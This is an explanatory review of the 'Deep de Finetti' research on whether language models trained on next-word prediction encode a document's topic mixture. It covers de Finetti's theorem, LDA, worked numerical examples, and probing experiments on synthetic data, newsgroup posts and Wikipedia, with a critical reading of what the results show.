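# "Deep de Finetti": do language models trained on next-word prediction infer a document's topics?

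## De Finetti's theorem and the argument from word prediction to topics

Large language models learn by predicting words, and nobody tells them what a document is about. In *Deep de Finetti*, Liyi Zhang, R. Thomas McCoy, Theodore Sumers, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked whether a model should still come to represent a document's topics, and whether probability theory gives a reason to expect this. All five were then at Princeton University, and they posted the paper on 21 December 2023. They reasoned from the training task to what a model that does it well must be like, as McCoy and Griffiths had also done that year in *Embers of Autoregression*. Their argument uses a theorem of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, and in their tests they recovered topics from models' internal states.

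Most of the models studied are autoregressive. An autoregressive model, such as GPT-2 or Llama 2, processes a text from left to right and at each point assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the words that actually came next get a higher probability. The network represents the text so far as a long vector of numbers, called an embedding, and its last layers compute the probabilities from that vector. Researchers can easily extract the embedding, but its numbers are unlabelled. Earlier work had found traces of syntax in such vectors, and the Princeton group looked for topics in them.

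A topic, in the statistician's sense, is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. One that favours "storm", "hurricane" and "winds" is recognisably about weather, though it is a human reader who supplies that label. The standard model of documents built on this idea is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats a document as the product of a simple random procedure:

1. Draw a topic mixture θ for the document, say 80% weather and 20% sport, from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of proportions that sum to one.
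2. For each word position, pick a topic at random in the proportions θ.
3. Pick the word at random from that topic.

The probability of a given word w is therefore a weighted sum over topics, p(w | θ) = Σₖ θₖ φₖ(w), where φₖ(w) is the probability of w under topic k. People don't write this way, but the procedure is useful because a statistician can work backwards from the words to infer which mixtures probably produced them. The whole collection shares the same topics, so a language model could store them in its weights. The mixture differs from document to document, so the model has to infer it from each document's text.

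### The theorem and the predictive form

A sequence is exchangeable when reordering its items in any way leaves its probability unchanged. LDA documents are exchangeable because the procedure that generates them doesn't use word positions. Exchangeable items need not be independent, as Korshunova, Degrave and colleagues (2018) point out in *BRUNO*, a paper on neural networks for unordered data. For example, a first "storm" makes a second one more likely because it is evidence about the document's mixture of topics.

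De Finetti's theorem runs in the other direction, from indifference to order to a hidden cause. For every infinite exchangeable sequence there is some latent variable θ such that, once θ is fixed, the items are independent draws from one distribution:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(x₁ | θ) · … · p(xₙ | θ) p(θ) dθ

De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite exchangeable sequence. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) defines a finite sequence as exchangeable if its distribution stays the same under every permutation of its n items, and an infinite sequence as exchangeable if its distribution stays the same under every finite permutation. A finite exchangeable sequence need not be a mixture of independent draws. For example, if one shuffles and deals two cards, one marked "storm" and the other "league", both orders are equally likely, so the pair is exchangeable. But the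 cards never match, whereas two independent draws from any distribution over the two words match with probability at least one half. Averaging over θ cannot reduce that probability to zero. The theorem does not apply to the cards because there is no third card to continue the sequence. The exact theorem covers a document only if it is part of a sequence that could continue indefinitely and remain exchangeable. LDA documents meet this condition because one can always draw another word.

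The step from the theorem to prediction takes four lines. By the definition of conditional probability,

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁, …, xₙ₊₁) / p(x₁, …, xₙ)

De Finetti's theorem allows one to rewrite the numerator:

= ∫ p(xₙ₊₁ | θ) · p(x₁ | θ) · … · p(xₙ | θ) p(θ) dθ / p(x₁, …, xₙ)

By Bayes' rule, everything in that expression apart from p(xₙ₊₁ | θ) is the posterior, the distribution over θ after the words so far:

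p(x₁ | θ) · … · p(xₙ | θ) p(θ) / p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ)

Substituting gives

p(next word | words so far) = ∫ p(next word | θ) p(θ | words so far) dθ

This is the posterior predictive distribution, the average of the forecasts under each possible θ, weighted by how plausible that θ is given the words so far. Korshunova and colleagues put the theorem in this form in 2018. They wrote that learning to fit an exchangeable model to sequences is implicitly the same as learning to reason about the hidden variables behind them, an idea the Princeton group later applied to text.

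The probability of a whole document is the product of its successive next-word probabilities, so a model that predicts each next word as well as possible also predicts whole documents as well as possible. If the documents are exchangeable, its forecasts must agree with the integral above. The network that Korshunova and colleagues built in their 2018 work is exchangeable by construction, and they remarked that it was unclear how to get an ordinary recurrent network to model exchangeable data. GPT-2 has no built-in guarantee of exchangeability, so the argument depends on the data being exchangeable and on the model fitting them closely.

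Ferenc Huszár, one of Korshunova's co-authors, writes in an undated note, *A Research Question*, that training a transformer (the type of network behind language models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2) on exchangeable sequences amounts to training it to perform implicit Bayesian inference. He means only that the model's predictions come very close to those of exact Bayesian inference on data consistent with the training mixture.

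### A worked example

In a simple example, a language has two words, "storm" and "league", and two topics, weather and sport. The weather topic gives "storm" a probability of 0.9 and "league" 0.1, and the sport topic gives the reverse. A document's weather share is either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal prior probability. If the share is 0.8, the chance of "storm" at any position is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the share is 0.2, the chance is 0.26.

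Now suppose the document begins "storm, storm, league". Under the higher share this opening has probability 0.74 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.142, and under the lower share 0.26 × 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.050. Since the two shares began level, the posterior for 0.8 is 0.142 / (0.142 + 0.050), or 0.74. Any other order of the three words multiplies the same numbers and gives the same answer. (One "storm" and the "league" cancel out, so a document consisting of a lone "storm" would also have led to 0.74.)

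The expected weather share is then 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644, and the chance that the next word is "storm" is 0.74 × 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.26 = 0.6152. A model trained on many documents of this kind would be penalised for any other forecast. It never receives information about topics, but to get 0.6152 right it has to do something equivalent to weighing the two shares.

Set out as an argument, the reasoning in *Deep de Finetti* goes more or less as follows:

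1. As far as their topics are concerned, documents are exchangeable.
2. So the ideal next-word forecast is an average over the posterior on some latent variable θ.
3. A well-trained autoregressive model comes close to the ideal forecast.
4. A model that comes close to this forecast represents the posterior, or something near it, in its embedding.
5. The latent variable θ is, or includes, the document's topic mixture.
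6. Therefore the embedding encodes the topic mixture.

The theorem guarantees that some θ exists, but not that θ is a topic mixture or that a human would find it meaningful. In LDA, θ is a topic mixture by construction, but for natural text this is a hypothesis. The assumption of exchangeability and the inference from what a model predicts to what it represents are more serious problems.

### Word order

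Text is not exchangeable. Reversing the words of a sentence usually ruins its meaning, and a language model that ignored word order would perform very badly. "Deep de Finetti" concedes this for syntax but argues that exchangeability is still a reasonable starting assumption for topic structure. A reader can still tell that an article is about hurricanes after its words have been shuffled.

Griffiths had worked out a version of this reply nearly twenty years earlier, with Steyvers and colleagues, in *Integrating Topics and Syntax* (2004). The paper starts from the observation that all words are subject to short-range syntactic constraints, which span a few words within a sentence, but only content words show the long-range dependencies that come from what a document is about. Its composite model handles the two with separate components. A hidden Markov model, which moves at random from one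 unobserved word class to the next, determines the class of the word at each position. Most classes, such as prepositions, have their own fixed distribution over words, but when the sequence reaches one special class, an LDA topic model supplies the word. LDA on its own is the case in which this is the only class, apart from sentence boundaries.

The composite model separated topics from syntax on real text. Plain LDA had to put every word into a topic, so "the", "of" and the comma appeared at the top of nearly every topic's word list. The composite model put prepositions, pronouns and punctuation into the syntactic classes, which left clean topics ("blood", "heart", "pressure" in one, "forest", "trees", "land" in another). LDA accounted for the words better than the hidden Markov model did on the Brown corpus, a collection of 500 documents, but the hidden Markov model did better on a larger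 collection of about 38,000 documents. The composite model did better than both on each collection.

In the composite model, the words of a document are not exchangeable as a whole, but the content words are exchangeable once their positions are known. To predict the next word well, a forecaster therefore needs to estimate the word's class and, in case it is a content word, the document's topic mixture. So the topic argument still holds, but only for part of the vocabulary, and which part depends on the collection. In a set of machine-learning conference papers, Griffiths and colleagues found that "model", "algorithm" and "network" were classed as syntactic words, because every paper used them in the same way. Even the content words are not exchangeable in a document that changes subject halfway through.

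The argument can also be made without exchangeability. A follow-up paper, *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (Zhang, Li and Griffiths, 2024), considers sequences whose hidden state changes from item to item, as in a hidden Markov model. Order matters in such data, but the ideal prediction is still an average, taken over the posterior for the state that produces the next item. Predicting well therefore still requires inferring something hidden. Exchangeability adds a single latent variable that stays fixed for the whole document, as a topic mixture should.

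### From forecasts to representations

De Finetti's theorem does not concern a model's internals, which can differ between models that make the same predictions. Korshunova and colleagues state that one can define the forecasts directly, without representing a posterior anywhere, and that the result is consistent with Bayesian reasoning as long as the process is exchangeable. A lookup table with the right forecast for every possible text would predict perfectly, and no one would think it contained a representation of topics.

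The follow-up paper supplies a repair. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) later enlarged it, with McCoy, Sumers and Zhu joining as authors, and *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2025) came out in the July 2025 volume of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* with the work on topics folded in. The repair begins from a fact about how these networks compute. Write the embedding of the first n words as f(x₁, …, xₙ). The final layers apply a further function g to the embedding, and to nothing else, to produce the forecast. Two texts with the same embedding must therefore get the same forecast. If the forecasts are perfect, the embedding has kept everything in the text that bears on the next word, which is to say that it is a predictive sufficient statistic s:

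p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(xₙ₊₁ | s(x₁, …, xₙ))

The argument is sound, but it sets only a minimum on what the model's embedding holds, not a maximum. An embedding that stored the entire text word for word would also be a predictive sufficient statistic, so the argument alone cannot show that a model has summarised anything.

How high is the minimum? Zhang and colleagues state a proposition for exchangeable sequences: an embedding from which a perfect forecast follows is a sufficient statistic in the ordinary sense, one that retains all the information about θ, and so fixes the whole posterior. Under LDA this is too strong. The probability of a word is linear in the topic mixture, and to average a linear function one needs only the average of its argument:

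p(next word = w | words so far) = Σₖ (expected share of topic k) × φₖ(w)

In the example above, the forecast can be calculated from the expected topic mixture alone, without the rest of the posterior, as 0.644 × 0.9 + 0.356 × 0.1 = 0.6152. If no topic is a weighted combination of the others, one can also calculate the expected mixture from the forecast, here (0.6152 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.644. So the argument does establish that a perfect forecaster's embedding must determine the expected topic mixture.

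The argument does not establish that a model must encode the entire posterior over shares. The example with only two possible shares hides this, because there the expected share determines the posterior. Suppose we add a third share, 0.5, as likely beforehand as the others, and a word "the" that makes up half of each topic. After "the, the", each share keeps its probability of one third. After "storm, league", the middle share has risen to 0.39 and the outer two have fallen to 0.30 each. The posteriors differ, but the expected share is 0.5 in both cases, so the forecasts for the next word are identical. A model could give the two texts the same embedding and still predict that word equally well.

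The proposition is wrong because Zhang and colleagues define "predictive" in terms of the next item only, while sufficiency for θ is equivalent to preserving the forecast for the whole future sequence. The difference affects later forecasts. If "storm" comes next, the expected weather share should rise to 0.596 after "the, the" and to 0.587 after "storm, league". But a transformer can use all the earlier words again when it makes the later forecast, so it doesn't need to store the spread of the posterior in the meantime. The follow-up makes a similar point about numerical data. Zhang and colleagues say that finding the mean in an embedding is unsurprising, since predicting the next number may require only the mean of the sequence so far, and that finding the variance as well would be better evidence that the network infers sufficient statistics.

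The argument also doesn't establish how an embedding encodes the expected topic mixture. Reversibly scrambling the embedding preserves this information, and the model's predictions stay the same if its final layers undo the scrambling. Researchers usually look for topics with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen embeddings, which could miss information encoded nonlinearly. In GPT-2 and similar models, the last step is a linear map followed by a normalised exponential. The logarithm of each word's probability is therefore linear in the final embedding, up to a constant shared by all words, but the expected topic mixture is linear in the probabilities themselves. The theory thus doesn't imply that a linear probe will succeed, so its success is an empirical finding.

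The argument also leaves open how a model behaves on texts unlike any in training, which is Huszár's concern in *A Research Question*. He imagines a model trained on sequences in which one of two tokens makes up either two thirds or one third of the total, and then tested on sequences in which it makes up half. In the running example with the original two shares, an exact Bayesian who read a document containing 505 storms and 495 leagues would be almost certain that the weather share is 0.8, and would give "storm" a probability of 0.74 when 0.5 would be a better forecast. Such documents are so rare in training that a model's score hardly depends on how it handles them, so training does not determine whether it copies the Bayesian's mistake, does better, or produces rubbish.

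### Masked models

The derivation carries over, with a change, to masked language models such as BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words from the visible words on either side. Under exchangeability the position of a gap is irrelevant, and the forecast for each hidden word is

p(hidden word | visible words) = ∫ p(hidden word | θ) p(θ | visible words) dθ

The posterior on the right is the same for every gap in the document, whereas an autoregressive model must in effect revise its posterior after each word. "Deep de Finetti" therefore calls the masked version less expressive and predicts that BERT will encode topics less well than the autoregressive models.

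The two-share example illustrates the loss. Suppose "storm, storm, league" is visible and two further words are hidden. A masked model gives "storm" a probability of 0.6152 in each gap. It cannot use one hidden word as evidence about the other, so multiplying the two gives 0.378 for a pair of storms. The correct figure is 0.423. An autoregressive model reaches this figure because, after the first additional "storm", its posterior for the higher share should rise from 0.74 to 0.89 and its next forecast for "storm" to 0.687. Still, the expectation is a judgement about which kind of training more strongly encourages a model to track topics, and one could have argued the opposite. A masked model bases every guess on words from both sides of the gap, so near the start of a long document it has far more evidence about the topic mixture than an autoregressive model has at the same point.

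## Tests on artificial documents whose topics are known

For the first experiment in *Deep de Finetti*, the Princeton group generated documents with the LDA procedure so that they knew each one's true topic mixture. The true mixture of a real document, such as a newspaper article, is unknown. Researchers can estimate it with LDA, but if a language model's embedding disagrees with the estimate, either could be wrong.

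### The linear probe

A linear probe estimates the mixture from a frozen embedding h as follows:

estimated mixture = softmax(Wh + c)

The matrix W has a row for each topic, so Wh + c gives one score per topic. The softmax turns these scores into proportions by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total of the exponentials. Training adjusts only W and c, to bring the estimates close to the true topic mixtures of one set of documents. The experimenter then tests the probe on another set.

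Zhang and colleagues use a linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in an embedding, so that the topic information has to come from the language model and not from the probe. If an embedding merely stored the document word for word, a deep network on top of it could learn to infer the topics itself, and its success would not be evidence that the language model had inferred them.

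Unfortunately, inferring topics in LDA documents may take little more than counting words. In the earlier example with two possible weather shares, every "storm" adds log(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05 to the log odds of the higher share, and every "league" subtracts the same amount. A linear probe given only the counts of the two words could therefore compute the posterior exactly. With five topics and a continuous range of mixtures, the sum is no longer exact, but the separate contributions of individual words still account for most of the inference.

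### Small models trained from scratch

The group generated 10,000 documents of 100 words each, using five topics and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and trained a small autoregressive transformer and a small BERT on them from scratch. They fitted the probes on 1,000 documents that the models had not seen and scored the probes on another 1,000. The score is the percentage of documents whose largest topic the probe identified correctly. With five topics, guessing would score about 20%.

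They repeated this for three values of α, the parameter of the Dirichlet distribution from which the topic mixtures were drawn. A low α produces documents dominated by one topic, and at α = 1 every mixture is equally likely. For comparison, they scored LDA itself and a "word embedder", which learns a vector for each word directly from the task of predicting the topics, without using a language model.

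| Top-topic accuracy (%) | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 87 | 82.6 | 79.6 |
| Word vectors trained for the task | 85.8 | 80.9 | 79.4 |
| Autoregressive transformer | 82.8 | 75.5 | 70.5 |
| BERT | 83.6 | 51.5 | 46.6 |

No method could score 100% here, because a hundred words are often too few to tell which topic has the largest share. At α = 1, the largest of the five shares averages 46% and the second largest 26%, and in nearly one document in five the two are within five percentage points. LDA assumes exactly the process that produced the data, so its scores show roughly what is attainable.

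Compared with LDA, the autoregressive transformer did well at α = 0.5, where it trailed by 4.2 points even though only the probe had received topic labels. The gap grew to 7.1 and then 9.1 points as the topic mixtures became more even. After next-word training, then, a linear probe could recover much of the topic information in the documents, but not all of it.

BERT's results are harder to interpret. *Deep de Finetti* predicts that masked models will encode topics less well, and BERT trailed the autoregressive model by 24 points at the two higher values of α, but it was slightly ahead at α = 0.5. The theory gives no reason to expect BERT's score to fall 32 points between 0.5 and 0.8, when LDA's fell only 4.4. A perfect masked forecaster would also need the expected topic mixture, just as a perfect autoregressive one does. The small BERT may have learned too little from a million words, because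 a masked model learns only from the words hidden in training, usually a small part of the text. The results fit the prediction at two of the three settings, but they are weak evidence for the reason behind it.

### Could the probe be doing the work?

The word vectors beat the autoregressive transformer at every setting and came within two points of LDA, even though they include no model of the document. Evidently a classifier with access to topic labels can learn which words go with which topics and add up the results. A more serious worry is that a probe on a transformer's embedding might be doing the same, provided the embedding preserves enough information about which words occurred. The probe's success would then not show that the transformer had learned anything about topics.

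To test whether the probe alone could explain the result, the group trained five transformers, each on a different dataset, and probed every transformer on all five datasets. The probes recovered the topic mixtures better when the transformer had learned from the matching dataset. The probe gets the same documents and labels whichever transformer is used, so what the transformer learns in training contributes to the result.

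The control doesn't show what that contribution is. Words from one topic tend to occur together, so a model that learns to predict them may give them similar vectors, and a running total of those vectors over a document would roughly estimate its mixture. In LDA documents, word order carries no information, so correct inference also consists largely of adding up what each word contributes, as the log odds above illustrate. The crossed design can show whether a model has learned the topics, but not whether it performs Bayesian inference or keeps an accurate running total of word associations.

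Another limitation is the probe's target, which is the single mixture that produced the document. In the two-share example, a probe must give one estimate for all documents beginning "storm, storm, league". The true weather share is 0.8 in 74% of them and 0.2 in the rest, so the estimate with the smallest average squared error is the expected share, 0.644. The target suits the theory, because a perfect forecaster's embedding must determine this expected share, but it leaves the posterior's uncertainty untested. Two documents may have the same expected mixture even though one is much longer and gives much stronger evidence for it, and the probe is not penalized for treating them alike. Top-topic accuracy is coarser still, because it counts a document that is 46% weather the same as one that is 90% weather.

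### Numbers instead of words

Zhang and colleagues studied uncertainty in the first version of *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (June 2024). They replaced documents with sequences from processes simple enough that the posterior can be written down exactly. In most of these experiments, they trained a three-layer transformer with 128-dimensional embeddings on 10,000 sequences of 500 items each. They then trained the probes on 3,000 other sequences and tested them on 1,000 more.

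In one of the three exchangeable processes, each sequence has its own mean and precision (the inverse of the variance), and its items are drawn from the normal distribution with those parameters. The other two produce tosses of a biased coin and waiting times from an exponential distribution. Zhang and colleagues first decoded the sufficient statistics, such as the mean, and then the moments of the posterior, which describe its centre, spread and shape. The decoded values closely followed the true ones. A linear probe left some discrepancies in the higher moments for the normal case, and a probe with one hidden layer reduced them.

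For a coin, the posterior after 500 tosses depends only on the number of heads. With the paper's prior, 100 heads always give a posterior centred on 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.018. An embedding that holds the count therefore determines every moment of the posterior, so decoding the spread is no evidence that the model separately represents its own uncertainty. The normal case is more informative because the spread of the items varies independently of their mean. The variance could be decoded from the embedding even though the next forecast may require only the mean. This may be a by-product, because a network that averages nonlinear functions of its inputs, such as squares, will carry information about spread whether or not it uses it.

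The probes also recovered the statistics from the embeddings when the test data came from outside the training range. The coins came up heads 20% of the time on average in training and 80% in this additional test, and the centre of the normal sequences moved from 1 to 5. This partly addresses Huszár's concern about unfamiliar texts, but he asked about forecasts, and this result is about embeddings. His example is also harsher because it allows only two possible proportions. The prior over coins allows any proportion, so an exact Bayesian who sees 400 heads in 500 tosses can still reach an estimate of 0.79.

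The theory alone cannot rule out an embedding that stores the whole sequence, so in another experiment Zhang and colleagues tried to decode all ten items from the embedding at the tenth. They recovered the tenth item perfectly and the mean and standard deviation of the ten well, but the other nine items only as noisy approximations. Some correlation with the earlier items was to be expected, because any item is evidence about the mean of its sequence. The result suggests that the embedding summarises the sequence rather than storing every item. However, the network hasn't necessarily discarded the details missing from the latest embedding, since a transformer can use the earlier items again.

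### Rectangles

In another test, the latent variable is one of 784 rectangles, and each sequence consists of points drawn uniformly from inside that rectangle. The corners lie on a grid numbered from 0 to 7, which allows 28 intervals on each axis and therefore 28 × 28 rectangles. Among rectangles that contain all the points, the posterior strongly favours the smaller ones. If two rectangles contain the same 20 points and one has twice the area of the other, the smaller is 2²⁰ (about a million) times more probable.

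The probe identified the rectangle 87.3% of the time from 20 points and 99.5% from 50. An ideal observer would choose the smallest grid rectangle containing all the points, and would be wrong only when at least one of the true rectangle's outermost rows or columns contained no points. Averaged over the 784 rectangles, that happens about 2% of the time with 20 points and almost never with 50. So the probe was close to ideal with 50 points, but about eleven percentage points less accurate than the ideal observer with 20.

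On a grid with alternating wide and narrow strips, accuracy fell to 66% and 88.5%, although an ideal observer would be right more than 90% of the time even with 20 points. Zhang and colleagues say that decoding gets worse as the task gets harder, and they leave the reason to future work. The probe could account for part of the shortfall, because it was trained on only 19,000 sequences, or about 24 for each rectangle.

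### Hidden states that change

Zhang and colleagues also tested data in which order matters, generated by a hidden Markov model with four hidden states and a vocabulary of 64 words. After n words, a perfect forecaster needs the posterior for the state that will produce word n + 1. To find out whether embeddings encode this quantity better than similar ones, they also tried to decode the posterior for the same state once word n + 1 is known, and the state assigned to that position by the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most likely path of states given the whole observed sequence. They tried to decode each quantity from the embedding after n words and from the one after n + 1.

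| Decoding accuracy (%) | Embedding after n words | Embedding after n + 1 words |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior for state n + 1, given n words | 90.8 | 66.6 |
| Posterior for state n + 1, given n + 1 words | 53.2 | 86.5 |
| Viterbi's choice for state n + 1 | 59.8 | 80.8 |

These are averages over ten random seeds, in the setting where the states' vocabularies are more distinct. The other setting gave nearly the same figures. The top left figure is the best in the table, as Zhang and colleagues expected, but some comparisons with it are unfair. The 53.2% and 59.8% scores are for targets that depend on word n + 1, which the model had not yet seen. No embedding could contain that information, so these low scores don't show what information training leads a model to keep.

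The 86.5% isn't much of a contrast either. Multiplying the posterior for the current state by the transition probabilities gives the posterior for the next state, which the embedding after n + 1 words should encode. The theory therefore predicts that this target will also be easy to decode. The probe recovers the network's previous forecast much less well, with 66.6% accuracy, even though the network has received all the words needed to reconstruct it. That forecast is out of date after word n + 1, so the result does suggest that embeddings are geared to predicting the next word, although the accuracy varied a great deal between seeds, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

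A model might also predict such data well from only the last few words. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests this explanation by using a forecaster limited to the most recent k words as a baseline for both predictions and representations. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did not make this comparison, so their result does not show how much of the earlier text the decoded posterior reflects.

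Other researchers study the same posterior but call it a belief state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* argues that predicting a process takes more structure than generating it, because a generator with three states is always in one of them, while an observer must track degrees of belief in all three. According to *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), Shai and colleagues trained transformers on a three-state process and found that the final layer encoded Bayes-like beliefs linearly, though less strongly at some points midway through training. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) also compares the intermediate layers with optimal Bayesian updates.

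*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports the test closest to real documents. It steered a language model through eight hidden states as it wrote, and trained a second model on the resulting text. A linear map from the second model's internal vectors recovered a noisier version of an optimal observer's beliefs about the hidden state. R² was only about 0.08 lower for a control model that had seen the eight states equally often but had not learned how one constrains the next. Evidently, some of the observer's beliefs can be recovered by recognising the current state from the words it produces.

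### Documents that are only partly LDA

In the July 2025 version of *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang and colleagues tested topics again with more realistic documents, in which only a fraction of the words come from LDA. This resembles the composite model of Griffiths and colleagues, where the topic mixture governs only the content words. The transformers represented the topics once enough of the words came from LDA.

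This condition would not apply to an ideal forecaster, because knowing the mixture improves its predictions as long as any words depend on it. A real model learns from a limited amount of text, and the benefit of tracking topics shrinks quickly as the fraction of words from LDA falls. If 20 of a document's 100 words come from LDA, the model has a fifth of the evidence about the mixture and can use it in only a fifth of its predictions.

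## Tests on newsgroup posts and Wikipedia articles

For its tests on natural text, *Deep de Finetti* used LDA's estimates in place of true topic mixtures. The Princeton group fitted an LDA model with 20 or 100 topics to a collection of documents, then trained the probe to reproduce the mixture that LDA inferred for each one. It tested seven language models trained by others: GPT-2 in three sizes, Llama 2 and its chat version, and two sizes of BERT. The results date from 2023, and far stronger models have since replaced all seven. In the enlarged follow-up of 2025, Zhang and colleagues also report that large language models encode LDA's topic mixtures in natural text.

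One collection, 20 Newsgroups, contains about 18,000 informal, email-like posts to online discussion groups. The other, WikiText-103, contains over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia articles that editors rated "Good" or "Featured". "Deep de Finetti" trained the probes on 11,314 posts and 28,475 articles, and tested them on 7,532 posts but only 60 articles. The scores below are the percentage of test documents for which the probe and LDA agreed on the largest topic.

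| Model | Parameters | Newsgroups, 20 topics | Newsgroups, 100 topics | Wikipedia, 20 topics | Wikipedia, 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 61.4 | 42.3 | 86.7 | 73.9 |
| GPT-2-medium | 355M | 62.6 | 42.9 | 88.2 | 74.2 |
| GPT-2-large | 774M | 62.4 | 43.1 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 62.6 | 43.3 | 87.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama 2-chat | 7B | 62.9 | 43.2 | 85.3 | 69.9 |
| BERT | 110M | 56.3 | 38.6 | 84.9 | 72.4 |
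| BERT-large | 336M | 55.2 | 38.9 | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 124M | 27.3 | 13.8 | 58.1 | 32.9 |

Random guessing would score 5% with 20 topics and 1% with 100. All the trained models scored far higher than that, and far higher than an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, so language-model training adds something that the probe can use. The trained models also did better on the whole topic mixture, as measured by total variation distance, the share of one mixture that would have to move to other topics to match the other mixture. Lower is better. With 20 topics, the smallest trained GPT-2 averaged 0.098 on the Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.247 for the untrained GPT-2. On the newsgroup posts, the averages were 0.211 and 0.322.

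The gap between the two collections may be due more to LDA than to the language models. The Wikipedia articles average about 3,500 tokens, which gives LDA plenty of evidence, but newsgroup posts are usually much shorter. The group also drew each target at random from LDA's posterior, which adds noise wherever LDA is uncertain. With 20 topics, all five autoregressive models scored between 61.4% and 62.9% on the posts, and noise in the targets could well have kept them from scoring higher.

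### Differences between the models

With only 60 test articles, an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about four percentage points. GPT-2-large's lead over BERT on Wikipedia, 88.5% to 84.9%, amounts to about two articles. The reported error figures are mostly smaller, but they measure variation between three runs of LDA, not variation from the choice of test articles. The untrained network's deficit of nearly 30 points is too large to be explained by that choice, but most of the ranking among the trained models could be.

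GPT-2 leads BERT by five points on the 7,532 newsgroup posts. That gap is well beyond sampling error, and it fits the prediction that masked models encode topics less well. But BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia and GPT-2 on web pages, which may have prepared GPT-2 better for informal posts. BERT also comes close to GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, so a model's topics can be decoded even if it was never trained to predict the next word.

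The results on model size fit the theory less well. Llama 2 has 56 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 and predicts text much better, so if topic encoding comes from predicting well, it should score clearly higher. It scored 1.2 points higher than the smallest GPT-2 on the newsgroup posts with 20 topics, but 3.5 points lower on Wikipedia with 100 topics. Noise in the target could hide an improvement on the posts, and sampling error could explain the lower score on Wikipedia. Llama 2 had the lowest total variation distance on Wikipedia with 20 topics, at 0.091, but the smallest GPT-2 was nearly as low at 0.098.

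### Topics or word counts?

An untrained GPT-2 can score 58.1% because its random weights still turn each word into a fixed, arbitrary vector. The average of these vectors over a document reflects which words occurred, so a probe trained on thousands of labelled articles can find the directions in this average that go with each topic.

*What are They Thinking?* (2026) recommends checking whether a probe's accuracy falls sharply when the experimenter randomises the embeddings. The untrained network is a more demanding control, because random weights preserve a good deal of information about the document, while random embeddings contain none. The paper also recommends compressing the embeddings, which shrinks the probe too, to see whether accuracy stays high. That would have been useful for comparing Llama 2, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, with the smallest GPT-2, whose embeddings have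 768.

Still, the control shows only that training helps, not that the trained models hold more than a well-organised record of a document's words. Testing that would require comparing them with a classifier that receives the word counts directly, or with word vectors trained for the task, which beat the transformer on the artificial documents. The natural-text tests include neither comparison. Since LDA itself uses only word counts, a good classifier that receives them might match GPT-2.

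Two further results in *Deep de Finetti* support the same conclusion. First, early layers encoded the topic mixtures about as well as late ones, although an early layer has done little more than look up each word and mix in some context. Second, the average embedding over all positions in the document worked best. Averaging is a good way to add up the contributions of individual words, but the theory concerns only the embedding at the latest position, and a model never uses a whole-document average to make a prediction. On artificial documents, the last embedding had worked best for the autoregressive transformer, so the natural-text scores are a less direct test of the theory than the artificial ones.

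### Topic decoding and prediction quality

If a model infers topics to predict words, it should predict better where its topic information is better. The Princeton group tested this with GPT-2 on the newsgroup posts. It took 100 evenly spaced positions in each post, trained a separate probe on the embeddings at each position, and compared the probes' accuracy with the model's perplexity. This analysis uses embeddings at single positions, as the theory requires. The probes were more accurate at positions where perplexity was lower.

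That could simply be because both improve as the model gets further into a post. To allow for this, the group fitted a regression to 701,243 individual tokens, with a separate adjustment for each post:

perplexity = 4.65 − 0.78 × position − 0.15 × correct + adjustment for the post + noise

Here "position" runs from 0 at the start of a post to 1 at its end, and "correct" is 1 if the probe identified LDA's largest topic and 0 otherwise. Correct decoding was associated with a 0.15 drop in perplexity, about as much as moving a fifth of the way through the post. With so many tokens the effect is statistically clear, but the noise has a standard deviation of 3.22, so knowing whether the probe was correct helps very little in predicting the perplexity of any single word.

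The perplexity figures are probably logarithms, since a raw perplexity of 4.65 would be implausibly low for GPT-2 on newsgroup posts. If so, a difference of 0.15 means a perplexity about 14% lower, which would be a considerable benefit if the topic information caused it.

The regression can't show that GPT-2 uses what the probe decodes, because the same correlation could appear even if it didn't. Perplexity usually falls quickly at the start of a text and slowly afterwards, and evidence about the topic also accumulates fastest at the start, so a linear adjustment for position removes only part of the correlation this creates. The adjustment for each post removes differences between posts, but predictability and topic information can also vary together within a post. For example, a signature with a name and telephone number is hard to predict and gives little information about the subject,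 while a paragraph about a hockey match may be easier to predict and more informative.

Another approach is to give a language model topic information and see whether its predictions improve. *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models* (Zheng, Vafa and Blei, 2023) examined four systems that do this. Each adds a topic model to an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary of it in a vector called the hidden state. Earlier papers had reported that the added topics improved prediction.

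Zheng and colleagues found almost no improvement when they compared each topic-guided system with a plain LSTM of similar size that could use all the earlier words in the document. On Associated Press news, the plain LSTM had a perplexity of 56.5, and two of the systems built on it had 56.6 and 56.8. One system beat its baseline on film reviews, with a perplexity of 64.8 against 66.6, but it was much worse on the British National Corpus. Many of the earlier gains had come from comparisons with an LSTM that reset at every sentence, which had a perplexity of 65.0 on the news articles. Some earlier evaluations had also let the topic model use words that came after the one being predicted.

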